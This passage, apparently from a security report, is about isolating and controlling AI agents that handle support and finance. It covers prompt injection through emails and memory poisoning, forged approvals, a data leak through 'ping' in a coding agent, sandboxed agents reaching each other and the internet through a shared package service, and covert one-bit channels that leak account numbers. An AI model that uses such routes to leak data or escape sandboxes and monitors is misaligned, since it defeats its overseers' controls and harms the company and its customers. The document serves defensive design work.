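Hermes and Agent Zero start each subagent from a prompt written for its role, so less carries over. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the frameworks having fewer features and warn that new features could introduce the same faults. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) similarly found no deliberate isolation between tasks in any of the agents it studied.

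A company could easily make this mistake by having its assistant create a "finance agent" that inherits all its context and access whenever someone asks about a payment. The diagram would show two agents, but the new one would start with the morning's customer email in its context and the payment token available.

### What a real split separates

A split between support and finance has to separate their contexts, credentials, memories and tools, but the agents can still run on the same model. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that separating privileges and partitioning memory may prove more durable than filtering prompts. The evidence so far fits this, because a filter has to recognise each new attack, while an agent can't be tricked into using a tool it doesn't have.

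To separate contexts, the company must start the finance agent without any of support's conversation and never send it a raw email. *AgentSys* (2026) separates contexts for tool results. A short-lived worker agent reads the raw result without seeing the main agent's memory, its conversation or the user's request. The worker returns only the fields the main agent asked for in advance, and the software checks their format. An instruction hidden in the result therefore can't stay in the main agent's context and influence its later steps.

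With separate credentials, the payment system rejects any request from the support agent. The twelfth wording reached Bob through the memory, and partitioning the memory would have closed that route.

Dividing an agent's tools among several agents isn't enough to stop prompt injection, because the orchestrator that coordinates them can still carry hostile text from one to the next. Companies may be tempted to do only this, since it is probably the easiest part of splitting an agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divided the tools in AgentDojo, a set of prompt-injection tests, among two to four specialised agents under an orchestrator. With no further protection, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. The study gives no attack rates for the undivided version, so we can't tell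 from it whether dividing the tools helped.

The designer must still decide how much the two agents may tell each other. Support can't answer questions about refunds if nothing passes between them, but free text can carry an attacker's instructions across. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) try a middle course by limiting the length of messages. One agent reads untrusted material and sends short hints to another, which can act but never sees the material. The reading agent also sees what the acting agent has done so far, so it only needs to supply what is missing for the next step.

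The safety of this design depends on short injections rarely defeating the strongest models. That may be true of text that tries to override a model's instructions. But a false account number is also short, and the acting agent can use it without disobeying its instructions. For payments, limiting the kinds of information that may cross the boundary seems safer than limiting the amount.

### What separation costs

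Extra agents can be expensive. In *AgentRadio* (2026), a team of four agents running Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.1% and cost $19.45 per task, about six times as much as one agent. Taking the best of six independent attempts by a single agent cost nearly as much but scored only 37.9%, so most of the team's advantage came from coordination. A security split restricts coordination, so a company that separates its agents strictly could pay for a team without getting its benefits.

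This probably overstates the cost for support and finance, because the four agents worked on one task, while these two would mostly do separate jobs. Only questions that involve both departments would need both agents. Dividing the tools also need not reduce the quality of the work. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that success on ordinary tasks, averaged over five models, was 71.0% with one agent and 71.7% with the tools divided.

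Separate agents may also fail to catch each other's mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that errors grew to 17.2 times a baseline when agents worked independently, and to 4.4 times when a central agent supervised and combined their results. But a central agent that reads everything from both departments is a new shared agent.

The agents also lose the chance to learn from each other. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, using a system called ShareMem. Each user's agent keeps that user's preferences private and adds general procedures to a common pool. For instance, the pool might contain instructions for booking a flight on a certain website, including a reminder to check the user's seat preference, but not the seats other users chose.

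On Mind2Web, a set of tasks on recorded web pages, the pool raised the rate of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points over separate memories, depending on the model. The test favoured sharing, because the users had no experience of their own with the websites. The researchers then took the model that had gained 4.10 points and varied how often users already had relevant experience. The gain fell to 1.30 points when users had such experience for about half the tasks, and disappeared when they had it for nearly all.

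For support and finance, the loss would probably be small. The departments do different work, so they have little to teach each other, and each would soon build up its own experience. The company could still pool procedures within each department.

ShareMem also provides some evidence against sharing more than procedures. When agents could also see other users' preferences, all four models had lower average success than with ShareMem on both tests that involved preferences. Some agents applied another user's preferences even though the records were labelled and the instructions forbade it.

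A pool of procedures is still a boundary that bad material can cross. When the researchers replaced expert demonstrations with agents' own, less reliable attempts, success fell by 5.90 points with the pool and by 1.53 without it. Bad material seems to matter more when it reaches the agents that have most use for it. The researchers didn't test deliberate attacks, but a procedure that an attacker had influenced might spread in the same way.

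### Is it worth it for support and finance?

One way to decide is to compare the expected saving with the cost. A split is worth making if

(P_shared − P_split) × L > C,

where P_shared and P_split are the chances of a successful attack in a year with one agent and with two, L is the loss from an attack, and C is the yearly cost of the split. The earlier illustration gave a 66.9% chance of a harmful finance action with a shared assistant and 9.6% with a separate one. If a successful attack costs $20,000, the split is worth up to 0.573 × $20,000 = $11,460 a year. If the finance agent is a subagent that inherits everything, P_split is about the same as P_shared, and the company spends C for nothing.

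The case for splitting is strong here because anyone can write to support, finance can pay people, and the two departments need to exchange very little. The support agent can send a refund number, and the finance agent can answer "paid" or "not paid". If finance had to read each complaint to decide whether to give a refund, the split would protect much less because the complaint would cross the boundary. In that case, the company could have a separate agent extract the order number, amount and reason, and have a person make the decision.

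The company should also avoid dividing the work within finance too finely. The agent that prepares a payment should see the supplier, the invoice, the account number and any recent change to that number, so that it has a chance of noticing something odd. It will still read invoices that outsiders wrote, and separating finance from support does not reduce the risk from those. Splitting the finance agent into a reader and an actor could help, provided the reader passes on all the details needed to judge the payment. Checks on the payment itself, covered in the next section, would still be necessary.

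Splitting the agent may not be worthwhile for two teams within support. If both read the same public inbox and can only draft replies, an attacker gains almost nothing by crossing from one to the other, because they can write to either team directly and both teams have the same powers. Separate agents would cost more and add very little protection.

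## What keeps a compromised shared agent from doing harm?

If the company keeps one assistant for support and finance because too much of their work overlaps, it should assume that an attacker will sometimes control what the assistant tries to do. It should therefore enforce its rules in the software around the model, which can check each action before it happens, limit the assistant's authority for each task, and restrict which data may influence which action.

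### A check before the payment

A **reference monitor** is software that approves or rejects every request to a protected system. In the running example, the company could put one between the assistant and the payment system.

1. A support worker asks the assistant to deal with a ticket. The software that starts the run records who asked and that this is a support task. The model can't change this record.
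2. The assistant reads a hostile email and requests a payment of $4,000 to a new account.
3. The monitor looks up the run. It ignores any reason the assistant gives for the payment.
4. The company's policy allows support runs to put refunds of up to $50 in finance's queue, and to do nothing else with money. The monitor rejects the payment and logs the attempt.

The monitor should hold the payment token, so that the assistant can't contact the payment system directly.

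Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, measured how much such a check helps when a reviewing agent has already failed. In their four-agent system, a Supervisor passed each task to a Researcher, which retrieved documents, then to a Validator, which approved or refused the task, and finally to an Executor, which could change a store of 1,000 email records. With the checks on, the Executor needed a signed token for the task and permission from a separate policy. The team ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, with each of three random seeds.

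In the memory-poisoning attack, a compromised routine replaced the Validator and forged its approval.

| Executor's checks | Unsafe tasks that bypassed review | Unsafe tasks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 100% | 100% |
| On | 100% | 0% |

The bypass rate doesn't measure how easily a model can be manipulated, because the researchers built the bypass into the test and the routine never called the model. Counting bypassed reviews separately from harmful actions is still useful, because a company that counted only bad payments might conclude that its reviewing agent worked when only the monitor was preventing them.

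The researchers also tried hiding a forged approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved. No unsafe task ran, even with the checks off, but the forgery made the Validator so strict that it blocked 49.1% of the legitimate tasks. An extra model call that removed forged approvals from the text cut this to 7.4%. The Validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, and the Executor's checks stopped them all. A reviewing agent can therefore be less strict when such checks stop the unsafe tasks it approves.

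### Signatures and policies

In the running example, a signed token might state that finance approved one payment of $400 to a specific supplier for a specific invoice. The issuer calculates the signature from the token's text and a secret key, so an attacker can't write a valid token or change the amount without the key, which would let them sign anything. The payment system also refuses a token that someone has already used.

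Safin and colleagues gave the memory-poisoning attacker the key and switched on one check at a time. The token check alone gave the same result as no checks, while the policy alone stopped every unsafe task from running. The comparison used a single seed, and the study didn't test an attacker without the key, against whom the signature should help.

The main policy got a perfect score, but it could hardly get a task wrong because it came from the same labels the researchers used to grade the tasks. They also wrote an independent policy, which listed the resources each action could touch and did not use the labels. It stopped every unsafe task too, but the same group wrote the tasks and both policies. A real company's policy would have to deal with requests that its writers had not foreseen.

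A monitor also protects only the routes that pass through it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how Claude Code, a coding agent, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running "ping", which tests a network connection. An injected instruction could make the agent ping a web address that contained secrets, which would send them out. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a shared package service, which also made internet requests that the agents could not make themselves. If the company's assistant can open the bank's website in a browser, a monitor on the payment tool won't stop it from paying someone there.

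### Authority that narrows at each handover

The monitor needs a record of what each task permits. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, use a record called a grant:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩.

Here h is the agent that holds the grant, p is its purpose, L is the kinds of data it may move, O is the operations it may perform, S is the places it may send data, d is how many further handovers it may make, and r records whether anyone has revoked the grant. Trusted software creates the first grant from the user's request. When the agent hands part of the task to another agent, the new grant must satisfy

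L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O, S′ ⊆ S, d′ < d,

and its purpose must fall within the old one. Suppose the assistant is working on ticket 482 and asks another agent to translate the customer's email.

| | Assistant | Translation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | support/ticket-482 | support/ticket-482/translate |
| Data | Customer's emails, refund status | Customer's emails |
| Operations | Read, draft, queue a refund, delegate | Read, draft |
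| Destinations | Draft folder, refund queue | Draft folder |
| Further handovers | 1 | 0 |

Neither agent can give itself or anyone else access to payments, because the first grant didn't include it. If the support worker cancels the ticket, the monitor revokes the assistant's grant and every grant that came from it, so a translation agent that starts work an hour later can do nothing. Expiry times could work the same way, with each new grant expiring no later than the one it came from, but the DelegateGuard prototype doesn't include them.

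DelegateGuard checks that the agent requesting an action holds the grant. Like the ownership of shared notes, this check doesn't distinguish between two departments that use the same assistant, so the company should treat each run of the assistant as a separate holder.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested 45 attacks across five office workflows, such as sorting email and summarizing contracts. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the attacker's action 42 and 44 times respectively, and the DelegateGuard monitor blocked every one. This was almost guaranteed, because each attack required an action that the grant ruled out. A comparison with a plain list of permitted destinations is more informative. DelegateGuard blocked all ten actions in which an agent either continued after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination, while the list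 allowed them all.

In longer conversations, where Qwen could try again after a refusal, attacks leaked data in 38 of 45 runs without the monitor and in 9 of 45 with it. Every legitimate task still succeeded. All nine leaks occurred in the code-review workflow, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read.

The monitor enforces whatever grant it receives, even a bad one. When the researchers added one outside destination to the grants for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The company could make the same mistake by letting support runs make payments during a busy week and forgetting to remove the permission.

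### What existing tools provide

A company that builds its assistant with a popular framework will probably have to add these limits itself. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) lists eight requirements for delegation between agents, including authority that narrows at each handover, short-lived credentials, prompt revocation, credentials that only the intended agent can use, and decisions made outside the model. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of them. MCP's authorization rules provide short-lived tokens that work on only one server, but they don't narrow authority between agents or record who delegated what.

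Dantuluri and Sundi based these findings on running LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and reading MCP's specification. None of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system, so this is a gap for developers to fill rather than a bug. Companies may not even use the protections that exist. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without any authentication.

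They also built a broker that issues a new token at each handover. The token permits only the delegated task, expires soon, and works only for the agent that receives it. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised agent at the end of the chain could perform an average of 1.5 out of 8,100 possible actions. With one unrestricted token for every agent, it could perform all 8,100. The exact ratio depends on how small the simulated tasks were, but the number of actions an agent can perform need not grow when the company adds tools. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so the broker adds little delay.

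Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on these ideas, and they didn't test a live model. Their broker also can't distinguish an agent from an attacker who successfully impersonates it.

### Labels that follow the data

Grants don't help in the finance director's case, because a run that reads a customer's complaint for the director may legitimately have authority to make payments. Information-flow control instead considers what influenced the decision to pay. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes software that labels each piece of data, copies the labels to anything the agent derives from it, and checks them before each tool call.

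Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two kinds of label. An integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything that depends on both kinds of data is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If a result z depends on x and y, then

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Suppose a customer called Ann complains about a late refund. Her email is untrusted, and Ann, support and finance may read it. The same people may read her refund record. If the assistant drafts a reply from these two sources, Ann may read the result, so the reply can go out. If a hostile passage in the email has made the assistant look up another customer, Ben, the readers of the draft are

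{Ann, support, finance} ∩ {Ben, support, finance} = {support, finance}.

The monitor then stops the reply to Ann, whether or not it mentions Ben.

The company could allow a payment only if the payee's details and the context in which the assistant decided to pay are both trusted. Once the assistant has opened Ann's email, the context is untrusted, so the assistant can't pay anyone for the rest of that run, even when the finance director is using it. This rule doesn't depend on detecting an attack. Labels would probably have stopped the Azure DevOps attack too, because the attacker wasn't a permitted reader of the confidential wiki page.

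The same rule also blocks legitimate refunds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the general problem "label explosion". Since nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a model used, the output has to carry the labels of everything the model read. A shared assistant reads from two departments, so its context could soon be too untrusted to act on and too confidential to send to anyone.

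### Planning without reading the email

Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. In CaMeL, a planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. A second model reads the untrusted text but can only return values to the program. For Ann's complaint, the program might read the email, use the second model to extract the order number, look up the refund and draft a reply. The email can supply a false order number, but it can't add a payment to the program.

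FIDES stores untrusted results in variables that the planning model can pass to tools without reading. The model can also open a variable, which makes FIDES more flexible than CaMeL when the next step depends on an email's contents. However, opening a variable makes the model's context untrusted, and the assistant can then no longer take sensitive actions.

Protecting each agent in this way doesn't protect a system of several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave CaMeL to three agents running GPT-5.2 and asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarising job applicants. The applicant database contained an attacker's instruction. The orchestrator's planning model never received the instruction, but its program copied the summary into a message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside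 address.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends to another into an instruction and a set of variables. The software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the running example, the instruction could be to look up the refund for the supplied order number, and the number would be in a variable that the receiving agent's planning model can't read.

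The table shows averages over five models. The attack rates come from the researchers' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, and the losses come from AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks.

| Protection | Successful attacks | Loss in task success, all five models | Loss, two strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | – | – |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points | 13.4 points |
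| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.8 points | 14.3 points |

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data. If Ann's email turned out to be about two orders, a program written for one would have no step for the other. Stronger models seem to anticipate more of these cases.

The guarantee applies only when each agent takes requests from a single parent agent. A finance agent that serves two departments' orchestrators has two parents, and Peters-Gill and colleagues leave this case to future work. They suggest starting a fresh session for each caller, with no conversation carried over. This is close to splitting the agent.

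The label-tracking software can also have faults. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that information-flow control is easy to get wrong, particularly where the label-tracking software connects to the rest of the system. Peters-Gill and colleagues accept that their version inherits one of CaMeL's faults, in which a value can keep a trusted label even though untrusted data determined it.

Labels must also stay attached to data saved in memory. If the assistant saves a note about a supplier's bank account in March without its untrusted label, the payment in April will pass the check. *SPA* (2026) therefore keeps the labels on stored results from one request to the next and hides their contents from the planning model.

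### A form instead of a message

The company can also let a temporary copy of the assistant read the email and return only a short form. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design, which could be used for refunds.

1. Before anyone opens the email, the assistant fixes three fields: an eight-digit order number, an amount of up to $50, and a reason, which must be "late", "damaged" or "charged twice".
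2. The temporary copy reads the email and fills in the form. It starts with the assistant's labels, so it can't avoid restrictions on data the assistant has already read.
3. Software outside the model checks that each value is of a permitted type, then discards the copy's context.
4. The assistant looks up the order and asks the monitor to queue a refund to the card that paid for it.

The form has no field for an account number or free text, so the email can't redirect the money or pass on an instruction. The email can still cause a false entry in the form, such as "damaged" for an item that arrived intact. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore leave the decision to trust a completed form to the company's policy. In the running example, a completed form could be enough to queue a refund but not to pay it.

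Across two sets of tests and three models, APPA allowed no successful attacks in 1,320 runs and completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks. The runs repeated only 44 different tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 separate tasks would be. On 20 multi-step office tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% with the full system and 56.5% without the temporary copies, and neither version allowed an attack. The temporary copies therefore made the system more useful, while the monitor kept it safe with or without them.

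Two FIDES configurations completed only 36–46% of the same office tasks and allowed 26–35% of attacks. These results show that labels can't make up for missing rules, but they are weak evidence about FIDES itself, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the configurations, which lacked several of the rules that the tasks tested, such as exactly who may receive a document.

Commercial support is at an early stage. Microsoft has added experimental labels to GitHub Copilot CLI and its Agent Framework, and GitHub's MCP server can attach them to its results. Copilot CLI doesn't yet enforce the rules for every tool.

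### Asking a person

When a rule blocks an action that may be legitimate, the usual solution is to ask a person to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that we should take these approvals into account when judging how much labels hinder an agent. Earlier tests found that information-flow control reduced task completion by up to 30%, but they compared it with agents that in practice would need a person to approve every important action. An agent with labels needs approval only when it can't show that an action follows the rules. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when planning, which reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

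Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse data, which marks it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This seems risky for a public inbox, because one careless click would mark everything in a stranger's email as trusted. Endorsing the three fields of a form would be safer.

People often approve agent actions they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who answered permission prompts approved 96 (40.3%) of the 238 actions they saw that went beyond the agent's task. Writing rules in advance did not help in an early sample, where the 16 participants who wrote their own policies blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach than the 34 who answered prompts.

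Repeated approval prompts seem to weaken human review. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it examined about agents and files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and that Microsoft wants only high-impact or uncertain actions to reach a reviewer.

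*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a reviewer can make a system less safe, based on a model of reviewer fatigue and not a study of people. Suppose a finance worker reviews every payment and refund, and is so tired that she stops only 60% of the hostile ones. If a monitor instead sends her a few requests a day, including 80% of the hostile ones, and she stops 95% of those, she stops 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of all hostile requests. These figures are invented, but they show how a selective monitor can help stop more attacks even though it misses some.

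*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. The monitor's prompt should therefore show the payee, the amount, any recent change to the payee's account number and where that change came from. The monitor should take these details from the request and the company's records, because a compromised assistant could write a reassuring summary. APPA also ties each approval to the exact request and lets it be used only once, so the assistant can't change the account number afterwards.

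### What still gets through

Some harmful actions break no rule. If the monitor allows refunds of up to $50 and finance approves them without much thought, 400 false claims would cost the company $20,000, and each would look ordinary. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting combined actions and enforcing rules while an agent runs the two main unsolved problems in authorizing agents. The company can cap daily refunds and have the monitor count them across all runs, but an attacker could stay under the cap and continue for longer. A low cap also delays refunds to honest customers.

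The policy itself may also be wrong. The company's managers might say that the assistant should "only pay real suppliers", and someone has to turn that into a rule about account numbers, amounts and records. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, nobody yet has a reliable way to prove that such a rule matches what the managers meant. Having a language model write the rule doesn't solve this, because the monitor would enforce any mistakes the model made.

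Information can also leak through permitted channels. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor can prevent this if it ignores the content and amount of what an agent sends. If such a monitor allows a harmless message to a place that an attacker can read, it must also allow a secret in the same kind of message, because it can't tell the two apart. This is why the code-review leaks got through. In one of their tests, a filter that looked for the secret stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks.

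A narrow channel slows such leaks but doesn't stop them. Suppose finance can answer support's questions only with "paid" or "not paid", and support passes the answers on to customers. Each answer carries one bit. An attacker who controlled the assistant during finance's runs could encode another customer's ten-digit account number in false answers. This would take 34 answers, since there are 10¹⁰ possible numbers and log₂(10¹⁰) is about 33.2. The company could make this harder by limiting how often a customer may ask about the same refund, and by having ordinary code read the payment status from the records so that the answer doesn't come from a model.
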